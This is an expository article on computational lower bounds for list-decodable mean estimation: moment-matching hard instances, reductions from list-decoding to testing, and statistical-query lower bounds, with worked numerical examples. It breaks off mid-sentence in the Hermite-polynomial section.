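# Computational lower bounds for learning when most of the data are adversarial

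## Estimating a mean when most of the data are adversarial

List-decodable mean estimation is the problem of estimating the mean of a distribution from a data set in which most points were not drawn from that distribution. The learner knows only that a small fraction of the points are genuine, and an adversary may have chosen the rest. The learner cannot guarantee a single accurate estimate under these conditions, so it returns a short list of candidates and succeeds if at least one is close to the true mean.

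The problem belongs to robust statistics, a field that has studied estimation from contaminated data since the 1960s, mostly on the assumption that the bad points are a minority. The case where they are the majority matters for crowdsourced data sets, unreliable sensors, and machine-learning systems whose training data an attacker can tamper with. Theorists know how accurate the best candidate on a short list can be, but not how to find such a list quickly, and since 2017 they have proved that several broad families of algorithms cannot do so. These results are computational lower bounds, which limit what an algorithm can do in a given time, even if a slower one could learn more from the same data.

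### The corruption model

In the standard version of the problem, the learner receives N data points in n dimensions. Of these, αN are clean, where α is between 0 and 1/2, meaning that they are drawn independently from N(μ, I), the Gaussian with unknown mean μ and variance 1 in every direction. The other (1 − α)N points are arbitrary. In *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) let an adversary with unlimited computing power choose these points after inspecting the clean ones. The learner is told α but not which points are clean.

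This adversary can add points but cannot remove any. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a model for a corrupted minority in which the adversary may also replace clean points with others.

The error of a list is the Euclidean distance from μ to the nearest vector on it, measured in standard deviations of the clean data. A typical draw from an n-dimensional Gaussian lies about √n standard deviations from its mean, so in a thousand dimensions even a clean data point misses μ by about 32 standard deviations. An error that depends only on α, and not on n, is therefore a strong requirement.

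### Why the answer has to be a list

Suppose α = 1/10. The adversary can add nine copies of the clean Gaussian cluster, each with the same number of points, and place all ten centres far apart. The clusters then differ only in their centres, so any of them could be the clean one. More data would not help, because even if the learner knew the distribution of the whole data set exactly, ten values of μ would be consistent with it. To guarantee that its list contains a vector near μ, the learner must include one near each centre. In general there can be 1/α such clusters, so the list needs about 1/α entries.

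Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, start from the same observation at α = 1/2, where the fake half of the data can be a shifted copy of the real half. They then ask whether such copies might be the only real obstacle, in which case returning a short list of candidate means would get round it. Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced the idea of returning a list in 2008, for clustering, by analogy with error-correcting codes. Charikar and colleagues expect on the order of log m trusted points to be enough to choose among m candidates, which would make a list more useful than it may seem.

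Four quantities are in play, and a method can look good on some of them by being hopeless on another: the error, the length of the list, the sample size N and the running time. Consider a crude procedure. Pick b data points at random, average them, write the average down, and repeat about (1/α)^b times. Some batch will probably consist of clean points only, and its average will lie about √(n/b) from μ. The procedure needs few data and hardly any work per entry. But to bring the error down to 1 it needs b = n, and with α = 1/10 and n = 100 the list then has 10^100 entries. For this reason the theory first fixes the length of the list, at O(1/α) or at most some fixed power of 1/α, and then asks what error the data permit and what that error costs in samples and time. (The notation O(·) hides constant factors.)

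### The best possible error

With unlimited computing time, a list of O(1/α) vectors can reach an error of order √log(1/α). Diakonikolas and colleagues prove this with a counting argument that relies almost entirely on Gaussian tails being thin. Along any direction, the chance that a clean point falls more than u standard deviations from the mean shrinks like exp(−u²/2), so a u of order √log(1/α) is enough to bring it below α/20. For α = 1/100, u is about 3.5.

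We call a location x a plausible centre if the data set contains a group of at least αN points such that, along every direction, all but a fraction α/10 of the group lie within u of x. The true mean μ is a plausible centre because, with high probability, the clean points form such a group once N is a large enough multiple of n/α³. The adversary can create other plausible centres, so we need to determine how many.

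If two plausible centres are at least 2u apart, no point on the line through them is closer than u to both. So when the data are projected onto that line, any data point in both groups must be an exception in at least one of them. Exceptions make up at most α/10 of a group, and two plausible centres that are far apart therefore have nearly disjoint groups.

Suppose there were 5/α plausible centres, every pair at least 2u apart, each with a group of αN points. Counted with repetition, the groups hold 5N points. There are fewer than 12.5/α² pairs of groups, and each pair shares at most α²N/5 points, so the overlaps account for at most 2.5N. The groups would then contain at least 2.5N distinct points, which is impossible because the data set has only N.

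The procedure builds the list by starting with any plausible centre and repeatedly adding another that is at least 2u from every centre already listed, until none remains. It stops before the list reaches 5/α entries. Since μ is itself a plausible centre, it must lie within 2u of some entry, or the procedure could have added it. The number of samples N grows only polynomially in n and 1/α, but the procedure is impractical because searching for plausible centres takes exponential time.

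The proof uses only the Gaussian's tails, so it extends to other clean distributions. If the variance is only known to be at most 1 in every direction, Chebyshev's inequality requires u to be of order α^(-1/2), and the error is of the same order. If the k-th moments are bounded (the averages of the k-th power of the distance from the mean along each direction, for an even k), the error is of order α^(-1/k). Diakonikolas and colleagues show that neither error can be improved for its class of distributions. Their example for bounded variance is a distribution in which every coordinate of a data point independently equals +(2α)^(-1/2) with probability α, −(2α)^(-1/2) with probability α, and 0 otherwise. The points whose i-th coordinate is positive make up an α share of the data, have variance at most 1 in every direction, and have a mean at distance (2α)^(-1/2) from the origin along axis i.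 Each of the n coordinates therefore gives a legitimate answer, and an algorithm that lists fewer than n/2 candidates misses at least half of these answers by a distance of order α^(-1/2), however much time it has.

### Why a longer list does not help

In the example with ten clouds, each false centre used up a tenth of the data. Centres that lie closer together can share points, so a somewhat longer list cannot do better than √log(1/α).

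Diakonikolas and colleagues make the sharing explicit. For any power p, they place m = (1/α)^p centres in random directions, each at distance 2c√ln(1/α) from the origin, with c = 1/(8√(p+3)). Random directions in high dimension are almost perpendicular, so any two centres are at least c√ln(1/α) apart. They then take the largest of the m Gaussian densities around these centres at every point, and rescale the resulting function to integrate to 1. If the integral before rescaling was at most 1/α, the new density is everywhere at least α times each of the m Gaussian densities. A sample from it could therefore be an α share of clean points around any one of the m centres, plus outliers.

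The integral is that small because the Gaussians nearly coincide. Each has a density at most 1/(2α) times that of the standard Gaussian centered at the origin, except in a region far from the origin along its own direction. The part of the integral outside these regions is therefore at most 1/(2α). Each Gaussian has so little mass in its own far region that all m regions together add almost nothing.

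This distribution gives the learner m equally good answers. A single vector can be within (c/2)√ln(1/α) of only one of them, so if a list has fewer than m entries, some centre has no entry within that distance. Because the power p was arbitrary, no list of length polynomial in 1/α achieves an error of smaller order than √log(1/α), provided the dimension is at least a suitable power of log(1/α). *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) shows that lists of superpolynomial length can achieve a smaller error.

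Both halves of the argument give the same threshold, a distance of order √log(1/α) between means. This is roughly the distance beyond which Gaussians that each account for an α fraction of the data can no longer share points. The data can therefore contain only O(1/α) such Gaussians at larger separations, but any polynomial number at smaller ones.

### What efficient algorithms achieve

Charikar and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm for estimating the mean when less than half of the data are clean. It needs a sample size N of order n/α, returns O(1/α) candidates, and has error O(√(log(2/α)/α)), which is α^(-1/2) up to a logarithmic factor. The algorithm assumes only bounded variance, and under that assumption its error is optimal up to the logarithmic factor, but it is far from optimal for Gaussian data.

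Diakonikolas and Kane explain this with a small calculation. Suppose the clean points are at distance r from all the others in some direction. They add about αr² to the variance in that direction, which is less than 1, the variance of a clean Gaussian, until r reaches α^(-1/2). So the covariance of the data set looks ordinary even when its mean is α^(-1/2) away from μ. Higher moments are more sensitive, because the same points add about αr^k to the k-th moment, which becomes noticeable once r passes α^(-1/k).

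In 2016 it was unclear whether any fast algorithm could exploit this. Charikar and colleagues pointed out that an error better than α^(-1/2) would also improve the best efficient methods for clustering, since one can treat any single cluster as the clean data and the rest as outliers. They took this as a possible sign of a computational barrier. Two papers dated 21 November 2017 then gave efficient algorithms with smaller errors. Diakonikolas and colleagues reach an error of α^(-1/k), up to logarithmic factors, for any fixed even k, with a list of O(1/α) vectors and running time (n/α)^O(k). Kothari and Steinhardt (2017), in *Better Agnostic Clustering via Relaxed Tensor Norms*, used the sum-of-squares method, a hierarchy of increasingly large convex optimisation problems. Their approach covers a much wider class of clean distributions, and using higher moments again increases the running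 time. Both papers also improved clustering. For 1/α equally large Gaussian clusters, the distance between centres that an efficient algorithm needs fell from about α^(-1/4) to α^(-γ) for any fixed γ > 0. These results are a reason for caution when the only evidence that no fast algorithm exists is that nobody has found one.

For any fixed k, the running time is polynomial, but the error is still a power of 1/α. The table shows how much this matters, omitting constant factors.

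| Clean share α | α^(-1/2) | α^(-1/4) | α^(-1/6) | √ln(1/α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 | 10 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 3.7 |

When one in a hundred data points is clean, the values in the columns after the first are so close that the omitted constants would determine their order. The difference becomes large when the clean share is tiny.

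To remove the power of 1/α from the error, k has to grow as α shrinks. With k of order log(1/α), the 2017 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues runs in time (n/α)^O(log(1/α)) and has an error of about log^(3/2)(1/α). They believed that an adaptation would reduce this to the optimal order, √log(1/α). *List-Decodable Sparse Mean Estimation via Difference-of-Pairs Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) achieved that order, with an error bound for Gaussian data of the form √k · α^(-C/k) for a constant C. Setting k = C log(1/α) makes the second factor constant, so the bound is of order √log(1/α). With a much smaller k, the second factor still grows as α shrinks.

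Chen and colleagues credit the 2022 work with an algorithm that takes n^O(log(1/α)) samples and returns O(1/α) candidates, one of which is within O(√log(1/α)) of μ with probability at least 0.99. The exponent arises because an n-dimensional distribution has about n^k separate moments of order k, and the method needs enough data to estimate them for k of order log(1/α). This growth is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent is logarithmic.

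### The gap, and why NP-hardness does not explain it

For a fixed α, n^O(log(1/α)) is a polynomial in n whose degree rises as α falls, but it is not polynomial in n and 1/α together. When n = 1,000 and α = 1/1,000, the exhaustive search needs some multiple of n/α³ = 10^12 points to reach the optimal error, while n^ln(1/α) is about 5 × 10^20, and the true exponent includes a further constant factor. The range between these sample sizes is an information-computation gap, where the data determine a good list but no efficient algorithm is known to find one.

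Diakonikolas and colleagues asked in 2017 whether any algorithm reaches error √log(1/α), or even some fixed power of log(1/α), in time polynomial in both n and 1/α. An unconditional proof that none exists is out of reach for now because it would settle whether P equals NP, as *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) explains for high-dimensional statistical problems in general. The usual substitute is a proof of NP-hardness, which shows that a fast algorithm for the problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

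NP-hardness, however, concerns algorithms that must succeed on every input, while a statistical algorithm only has to succeed on most of the data sets drawn at random from its model. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* illustrates the difference with cliques, sets of vertices in a network that are all linked to one another. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, but efficient algorithms can find a large enough clique hidden in a random network.

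Mean estimation falls between these cases because an adversary can choose the outliers arbitrarily, but the clean points are still drawn from a Gaussian. A natural algorithm for achieving small error would have to decide whether an arbitrary set of points has bounded higher moments, which Diakonikolas and Kane note appears to be computationally intractable. The 2017 algorithms succeed despite this apparent worst-case hardness because Gaussian data satisfy stronger conditions that are easy to check.

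*Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (2020) cites a series of obstacles to deriving the hardness of typical inputs from P ≠ NP, even by cleverer arguments. The best-known result for learning problems is by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, who showed in 2008 that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if certain standard kinds of reduction proved learning hard on the basis of NP-hardness. The hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly hard problem classes built on top of NP, and few theorists expect it to collapse.

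*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) overcomes this obstacle in one setting, giving the first gap between data and computation that follows from NP-hardness. The learner has to identify an unknown function from examples of its values. Each function belongs to a logical formula, and its values encode, in an error-correcting code, an assignment of truth values that satisfies the formula. A single informative example reveals the formula, after which a learner with unlimited time can find the assignment by brute force. An efficient learner needs enough examples to reveal most of the assignment directly, and that number is proportional to the assignment's length. The construction works because a hard problem can be encoded in the function to be learned. There is no obvious way to encode one in the mean of a Gaussian, and the evidence for a gap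 there comes from a different kind of theorem, which shows that particular families of algorithms must fail.

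## The hard instance: outliers that hide the clean data by matching moments

To prove that a family of algorithms cannot solve list-decodable mean estimation, it is enough to find data on which every algorithm in the family fails. The known lower bounds use essentially one kind of data set. Its clean points are centred far from the origin in one hidden direction, and its outliers are chosen so that the whole data set resembles a standard Gaussian centred at the origin.

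### Moments and hidden directions

The i-th moment of a distribution on the line is the average of x^i. The first moment is the mean, and when the mean is zero, the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth gives extra weight to points far from the centre. For the standard Gaussian, the first six moments are 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 15. In n dimensions, the moments of order i are the averages of all products of i coordinates, and there are about n^i of them.

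A hidden-direction distribution combines a distribution A on the line with a unit vector v in n dimensions. The component of a data point along v follows A, and its components in all perpendicular directions are independent standard Gaussians. The density is

P_v(x) = A(v·x) · (2π)^(−(n−1)/2) · exp(−‖x − (v·x)v‖²/2).

If A is the standard Gaussian, P_v is N(0, I) for every v. Otherwise, projecting the data onto v reveals A's shape, but projections onto most other directions look almost standard Gaussian.

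In the resulting testing problem, a learner receives data from either N(0, I) or P_v, where v is a uniformly random direction. The learner knows A but not v, and has to decide which distribution produced the data. Researchers call this non-Gaussian component analysis. In *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024) trace the name to 2006 work in signal processing that aimed to find the interesting directions in a high-dimensional data set.

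*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017; first appeared in 2016) introduced the use of such distributions as a general source of lower bounds. It applied them to learning mixtures of Gaussians, among other problems. For mixtures, A consists of several narrow Gaussians side by side, so in n dimensions the clusters look like parallel pancakes. Every application needs a distribution A that matches as many moments of the standard Gaussian as possible and makes P_v a valid instance of the learning problem.

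The low moments of A have to match the Gaussian's because a learner could easily detect a difference in one of them. If the m-th moment differs, some of the order-m averages of P_v differ from those of N(0, I), and a learner can find the difference by estimating all of them, which takes time about n^m. If instead the first k moments of A match the Gaussian's, all the n-dimensional moments of P_v up to order k match those of N(0, I). This is because averaging any polynomial of degree at most k in the coordinates of x over the directions perpendicular to v leaves a polynomial of degree at most k in v·x, whose average depends only on the first k moments of A. The lowest moments that carry any information about v are then those of order k + 1, and there are about n^(k+1) of them.

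Trying random directions does not avoid this difficulty. If a unit vector u has inner product t with v, the projection of the data onto u is distributed like t·a + √(1 − t²)·g, where a follows A and g is an independent standard Gaussian. For a random u in high dimension n, t is typically about 1/√n, so g dominates. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that when A matches k moments, the difference between this projection and a Gaussian shrinks at least as fast as t^k, up to a factor that depends on k. An algorithm that relied on random projections would need exponentially many to find a useful one.

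### Matching two moments

The case k = 2 needs only arithmetic. Suppose one data point in ten is clean and the clean points follow N(2, 1) along v. The outliers must then give the whole mixture a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

The clean points contribute 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the mean, so the outliers must have mean −0.2/0.9 ≈ −0.222. The clean points contribute 0.1 × (1 + 2²) = 0.5 to the second moment, which leaves 0.5 for the outliers. If s² is their variance, then 0.9 × (s² + 0.222²) = 0.5, so s² ≈ 0.506. Gaussian outliers with this mean and variance complete the mixture.

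| Moment | Contribution of clean points | Contribution of outliers | Mixture | Standard Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.40 | −0.31 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.30 | 0.83 | 5.13 | 3 |

In n dimensions, the data now have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, although the mean of the clean points is 2 standard deviations from the origin. A method that uses only means and variances cannot distinguish these data from N(0, I). Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that the algorithm of Charikar and colleagues uses only the first two moments, which is why it does no better on Gaussian data than on data assumed only to have bounded variance.

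The third moment does differ, but how hard the difference is to detect depends on whether the learner knows v. A learner who knows v can project the data onto it and needs only a few hundred points to tell 1.09 from 0. Now suppose the learner does not know v, n = 100, and every coordinate of v is 0.1 or −0.1. Each third-order average then differs from its Gaussian value of zero by 1.09 × 0.1³, or about 0.001, and it takes around a million data points to reduce the sampling error of a single average to that size. There are about 170,000 third-order averages. A learner can pool them to reduce the number of data points needed, but must then work with all of them together.

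How far from the origin can the clean mean be before this balancing fails? For a general clean share α and clean mean μ, the outliers need mean −αμ/(1 − α). The condition on the second moment is

α(1 + μ²) + (1 − α)(s² + α²μ²/(1 − α)²) = 1,

which simplifies to

s² = 1 − αμ²/(1 − α)².

The outliers' variance must be positive, so μ must be below (1 − α)/√α. This limit is about 2.8 for α = 1/10, 9.9 for α = 1/100 and 100 for α = 1/10,000. A differently shaped outlier distribution could not raise it, because the calculation uses only the outliers' mean and variance. At the limit, all outliers would have the same component along v, but at half the limit the variance of that component is still 3/4.

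For small α, the limit is almost exactly α^(−1/2), the usual error scale of methods that use only two moments. These methods cannot rule out a clean mean at that distance in any direction.

### Matching more moments

To defeat algorithms that use higher moments, the outliers have to match those as well. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove in their 2017 work on list-decoding that this is possible for any number of moments k, provided that the clean mean is closer to the origin. For every k, there is a constant c_k > 0 such that, for all sufficiently small α, some distribution of the form

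A = αN(μ, 1) + (1 − α)E, with μ = c_k·α^(−1/k),

has the same first k moments as N(0, 1). The density of the outlier distribution E is at most twice that of the standard Gaussian at every point. The constant gets smaller as k grows, but it does not depend on α or on the dimension. This moment-matching lemma is now textbook material, covered by Diakonikolas and Kane, in *Algorithmic High Dimensional Robust Statistics*.

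The power −1/k is the best possible for even k. An even power is never negative, so the outliers cannot cancel the clean points' contribution to the k-th moment, which is at least αμ^k. So αμ^k can be at most the k-th moment of the standard Gaussian, which is 3 for k = 4 and 15 for k = 6. At α = 1/10,000, this limits μ to 100 for two moments, about 13 for four, and about 7 for six.

Gaussian outliers have only a mean and a variance to adjust, so they can match two moments but not k. The proof therefore starts from the standard Gaussian density G and reshapes it between −1 and 1:

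E(x) = G(x) + p(x) for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and E(x) = G(x) elsewhere,

where p is a polynomial of degree k. Writing M_i(μ) for the i-th moment of N(μ, 1), the moments of A match if

∫ p(x)·x^i dx = −(α/(1 − α))·(M_i(μ) − M_i(0)) for i = 0, 1, ..., k,

with the integral running from −1 to 1. For i = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so p adds as much probability as it removes and E still integrates to 1. The other k equations make p cancel the amount by which the clean points raise each moment.

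These are k + 1 linear equations for the k + 1 coefficients of p, and they have exactly one solution. Otherwise there would be a non-zero polynomial q of degree at most k with ∫ q(x)·x^i dx = 0 for every i from 0 to k. Multiplying each equation by the coefficient of x^i in q and adding them gives ∫ q(x)² dx = 0, which is impossible because q is non-zero.

A solution is useful only if E is a probability density, so p must not make E negative. On the interval from −1 to 1, G is smallest at the ends, where it equals 1/√(2πe) ≈ 0.242. If p stays between −0.242 and 0.242, then E lies between 0 and 2G. The remaining task is to bound the size of p.

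The proof does this with the Legendre polynomials L_0, L_1, L_2 and so on, where L_i has degree i. They suit the task because they are orthogonal on this interval, meaning that the integral of L_i·L_j is zero whenever i and j differ, and because their values there never leave the range from −1 to 1. If p = a_0L_0 + a_1L_1 + ... + a_kL_k, orthogonality gives each coefficient separately:

a_i = −((2i + 1)/2)·(α/(1 − α))·(average of L_i under N(μ, 1) − average of L_i under N(0, 1)).

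Moving a Gaussian by a distance μ ≥ 1 changes the average of a degree-i polynomial by at most a constant times μ^i, so |a_i| is at most a constant times αμ^i. Each |L_i| is at most 1 on the interval, so |p| is at most the sum of the |a_i|, which is at most C_k·αμ^k for some constant C_k. This bound is below 0.242 when μ is at most a constant times α^(−1/k), and the lemma follows.

For k = 2 the polynomial can be written out in full:

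p(x) = −(α/(1 − α))·(1.5μx + 1.875μ²(3x² − 1)).

The quadratic term moves probability from near the ends of the interval to the middle, which reduces the variance of the outliers. The linear term moves their mean slightly to the left. |p| is largest at x = 1, where it equals (α/(1 − α))·(1.5μ + 3.75μ²). At α = 1/10,000, this reaches 0.242 when μ is about 25, which is a quarter of the limit for two moments. At that distance the clean points add about 0.06 to the variance, and the outliers offset this by being slightly more concentrated. The construction is designed for small α. At α = 1/10 it allows a μ of only about 0.6, compared with 2 in the Gaussian example.

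### Why no single outlier stands out

The distribution A becomes an instance of list-decodable mean estimation when it is placed along a direction v. Its clean part N(μ, 1) combines with standard Gaussians in the perpendicular directions to give N(μv, I), so

P_v = αN(μv, I) + (1 − α)E_v,

where E_v follows E along v and is standard Gaussian in the perpendicular directions. The data contain an α share of Gaussian points with mean μv, as the problem requires. The adversary here is much weaker than the model allows, because it draws every outlier independently from a fixed distribution and never looks at the clean points. A lower bound for such data therefore holds for stronger adversaries too.

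The factor of two in the lemma carries over to n dimensions. The density of E_v at any point is at most twice that of N(0, I), because the two differ only along v. So a region that contains a share q of a standard Gaussian cloud contains at most a share 2q of the outliers. If a filter discards every point in a region that would hold 1 in 1,000 standard Gaussian points, such as all points unusually far from the origin, it discards at most 2 in 1,000 of the outliers. The outliers are abnormal only as a group, because they fall in ordinary regions in unusual proportions.

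The clean points are the ones far from the origin along v, so a learner who knew v could pick them out easily when μ is large. But in high dimension, their overall distance from the origin does not distinguish them. The squared distance averages n + μ² for clean points, compared with n for a standard Gaussian, and it varies from point to point by about √(2n). With μ = 2 and n = 100, the excess is 4 and the spread is about 14. At μ = 25 the excess is about 630, so the clean points blend in only when n is far above 200,000. The lower bounds likewise hold only when the dimension is large compared with some function of 1/α and k.

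A large sample from P_v is enough to determine the mean, unlike in the ten-cluster example, where several means remain equally plausible. This is because P_v is non-Gaussian along v and exactly Gaussian in every perpendicular direction. The exhaustive search from the previous section would return a short list with a vector near μv, so the difficulty is in finding v quickly.

### From list-decoding to testing

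The testing problem is much less demanding than the original one because the learner only has to decide whether a hidden direction exists, without identifying it or the clean mean. If any good list-decoder can be turned into a test, and testing is hard, then finding μv must be hard too.

One way to do this is to check the candidates against fresh data. Suppose α = 1/10,000, μ = 25, and a list-decoder guarantees that at least one of its candidates is within μ/4 of μv. That candidate's direction is close enough to v that the clean points are centred more than 24 standard deviations from the origin along it. Among 100,000 fresh data points, about ten will be clean, and nearly all of these will lie beyond 12 standard deviations in that direction. Standard Gaussian data would almost never contain even one point that far out in the direction of any candidate the learner checked.

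*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) uses a different procedure, which compares the outputs of two runs without using the data again. The procedure was originally for regression, and the version for means works as follows.

1. Split the data into two halves.
2. Choose a random rotation R, independently of the data, and apply it to every point in one half.
3. Run the list-decoder on each half separately, then apply the inverse of R to the candidates from the rotated half.
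4. Discard every candidate whose length is not between 3μ/4 and 5μ/4.
5. Answer "P_v" if some remaining candidate from one list lies within μ/2 of a remaining candidate from the other, and "N(0, I)" otherwise.

If the data come from P_v, the list from the unrotated half contains a vector within μ/4 of μv. The rotated half has clean mean R(μv), so its list, after the inverse rotation, also contains a vector within μ/4 of μv. These two vectors have suitable lengths and are at most μ/2 apart, so the procedure gives the right answer.

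If the data come from N(0, I), rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged. The rotated half therefore contains no information about R, and undoing the rotation gives each candidate from that half a random direction, unrelated to the other list. Two vectors of the permitted lengths can lie within μ/2 of each other only if the inner product of their directions is at least 7/9. In 100 dimensions, the inner product of a fixed direction and a random one has standard deviation 0.1, so a match would have to be almost eight standard deviations above the mean. This part of the argument holds whatever the list-decoder returns on purely Gaussian data, even if it returns vectors of length μ.

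The procedure runs the list-decoder twice and compares all pairs of candidates, so the extra time grows with the square of the list's length. With random rotations, the chance of an accidental match is at most the square of the list's length times a quantity exponentially small in a power of n. In 2022, Diakonikolas and colleagues gave a version that only shuffles the coordinates and flips their signs at random, because they needed to preserve vectors with few non-zero coordinates. Its failure probability is at most the square of the list's length divided by n, which is 1% for lists of ten candidates in 10,000 dimensions. They also noted that both statistical-query algorithms and low-degree polynomial tests, the two main families in the lower bounds, can carry out the reduction.

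A fast list-decoder with error at most (c_k/4)·α^(−1/k) would therefore give a fast test for a hidden direction along which the first k moments are Gaussian. The optimal error, of order √log(1/α), grows more slowly than any fixed power of 1/α as α shrinks. An algorithm that achieved it would therefore give such a test for every fixed k once α was small enough, even though the distributions with and without the hidden direction have the same moments up to order k.

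### Why exponentially many directions defeat long lists

The reduction becomes unreliable for very long lists, because more pairs mean more accidental matches. In 2024, Diakonikolas and colleagues remarked that there may be no simple, lossless reduction from list-decoding to testing, and they bounded the original search problem directly. The 2017 list-decoding paper also bounded it directly, using a geometric fact about high-dimensional space.

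In n dimensions, at most n directions can be mutually perpendicular, but exponentially many can be almost perpendicular. For any fixed c between 0 and 1/2, Diakonikolas and colleagues find a set of 2^(Ω(n^c)) unit vectors in which every pair has an inner product of at most n^(c−1/2) in absolute value, a bound that is close to zero for large n. Here Ω(n^c) means at least a positive constant times n^c.

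Each of these vectors is a possible hidden direction v, with a clean mean at μv. If two directions v and w have inner product at most 1/2, then the distance between μv and μw is

μ·√(2 − 2v·w) ≥ μ.

No candidate can be within μ/10 of both, since the two would then be at most μ/5 apart. Each entry on the list is therefore correct for at most one direction in the set, so a list of m entries covers at most m directions. If m is small compared with the number of directions, the list misses nearly all of them. To do better than guessing, an algorithm has to extract information about v from the data, and the lower bounds limit how efficiently each family of algorithms can do this.

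Diakonikolas and colleagues strengthen this argument by considering all directions instead of a selected set. If a candidate is within μ/10 of μv, its angle to v is less than 6 degrees. The directions that close to a given candidate form a small cap on the sphere, whose share of the surface shrinks exponentially with the dimension n, roughly like (1/10)^n. In 100 dimensions, the cap covers less than one part in 10^99 of the sphere, so an algorithm with no information about v would need a list of around 10^100 candidates to have a reasonable chance of including a good one.

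## The statistical-query lower bound

A statistical-query (SQ) algorithm learns about a distribution only by asking for approximate averages, without seeing individual data points. Many standard methods work this way or can be made to with small changes. On the hard instance from the previous section, an SQ algorithm must obtain very precise averages, ask for exponentially many of them, or return an exponentially long list.

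### Learning from averages

Kearns introduced the model in the 1990s for learning from labelled examples. The algorithm chooses a query, which is a function q that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every possible data point. An oracle called STAT(τ) replies with some number r that satisfies

|r − E[q(x)]| ≤ τ,

where E[q(x)] is the average of q over the distribution and τ is the tolerance. The algorithm can choose each query in light of earlier replies and can do any amount of computation in between.

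A spectral method, for example, can estimate the covariance matrix by querying the average of x_i·x_j for every pair of coordinates, after cutting off extreme values and rescaling the rest to fit between −1 and 1. It then computes eigenvectors from the replies. Moment and tensor methods do the same with products of more coordinates. Expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning points to clusters and recomputing the cluster centres, computes each new centre as a ratio of two averages. Gradient descent also fits the model because the gradient of a training loss is an average over data points, and Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala developed SQ versions of such methods for convex optimisation. When Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced hidden-direction lower bounds, every known algorithm with a non-trivial guarantee for the problems they studied was an SQ algorithm or easy to convert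 into one.

The SQ model excludes methods that depend on the exact values of individual points. The main example is lattice-basis reduction, which quickly solves some hidden-direction problems that no efficient SQ algorithm can solve. Low-degree polynomial tests are a separate family, though *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* notes that their limits are closely related to those of SQ algorithms.

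The SQ model does not limit computation between queries, so proving an SQ lower bound only requires showing that the replies contain too little information. The proof therefore needs no unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

### From tolerance to sample size

The average of N independent values between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 1/√N. A learner with data instead of an oracle can therefore answer one query to within τ using about 1/τ² data points, or about 10,000 points for a tolerance of 0.01. The learner can reuse the same data for many queries if it chooses the queries before seeing the data. To answer a million queries with 99% confidence, it needs about 40/τ² points.

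The correspondence is only approximate. The oracle may return the least helpful number within the tolerance, whereas sampling errors are random. Sampling is also more accurate for rare events. If a region contains one data point in 10,000, a sample of a million will have about 100 points in it, give or take 10. The estimated share is accurate to about 0.00001, a hundred times better than 1/√N. A second oracle, VSTAT(t), matches the behavior of a sample of t points more closely. For a query with values between 0 and 1 and average p, its tolerance is the larger of 1/t and √(p(1 − p)/t). Diakonikolas and colleagues use both oracles, and either can replace the other with a polynomial loss in accuracy.

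An SQ algorithm can succeed with modest accuracy if it makes enough queries. It can run the earlier check of a candidate direction, with α = 1/10,000 and μ = 25, by querying the share of data more than 12 standard deviations out along that direction. The answer is about 1/10,000 for directions near v and practically zero for Gaussian data, so a tolerance of 1/40,000 is enough in any dimension, but the algorithm has to try exponentially many directions. As Diakonikolas and colleagues stress, SQ lower bounds of this kind therefore limit running time and do not show that the data are insufficient.

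### An oracle that always describes a standard Gaussian

The proof supposes that the data come from P_v for a random direction v, but that the oracle answers every query with the average of q under N(0, I). Such a reply contains no information about v. It is a legitimate reply as long as

|E_{P_v}[q] − E_{N(0,I)}[q]| ≤ τ.

A query is useful only for directions v that violate this inequality. The core of the 2024 proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues is that, when A matches k moments and τ is at least about n^(−k/4), each query is useful for only an exponentially small share of directions.

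A union bound completes the argument. This oracle's replies do not depend on v, so once the algorithm has made its random choices, its whole sequence of queries is fixed, even if it chooses each query based on earlier replies. If each query is useful for at most a fraction δ of directions, then Q queries are useful for at most a fraction Qδ. Unless Q is close to 1/δ, the oracle can give the Gaussian reply to every query for almost every v. The algorithm then behaves exactly as it would on N(0, I), so it cannot reliably tell the two cases apart.

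The argument also applies directly to list-decoding. Because the replies are uninformative, nearly all directions remain equally likely, so by the cap argument of the previous section, only an exponentially long list is likely to succeed.

### Expanding a query in Hermite polynomials

To show that most directions make a query useless, the proof splits the query into parts of different degrees. The Hermite polynomials are

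He_i(t) = (−1)^i · e^(t²/2) · (d^i/dt^i) e^(−t²/2),

and the first five are 1, t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t and t⁴ − 6t² + 3. Dividing by √(i!) gives the normalised versions h_i. Under N(0, 1), the average of h_i·h_j is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Since h_0 is the constant 1, every other h_i has average zero.

Let a_i be the average of h_i under A. If A matches k moments of the standard Gaussian, it gives every polynomial of degree at most k the same average as the Gaussian does, so a_1, ..., a_k are all zero. In the earlier example with one clean point in ten at distance 2 and Gaussian outliers, only two moments match. The third and fourth moments were 1.09 and 5.13, which gives

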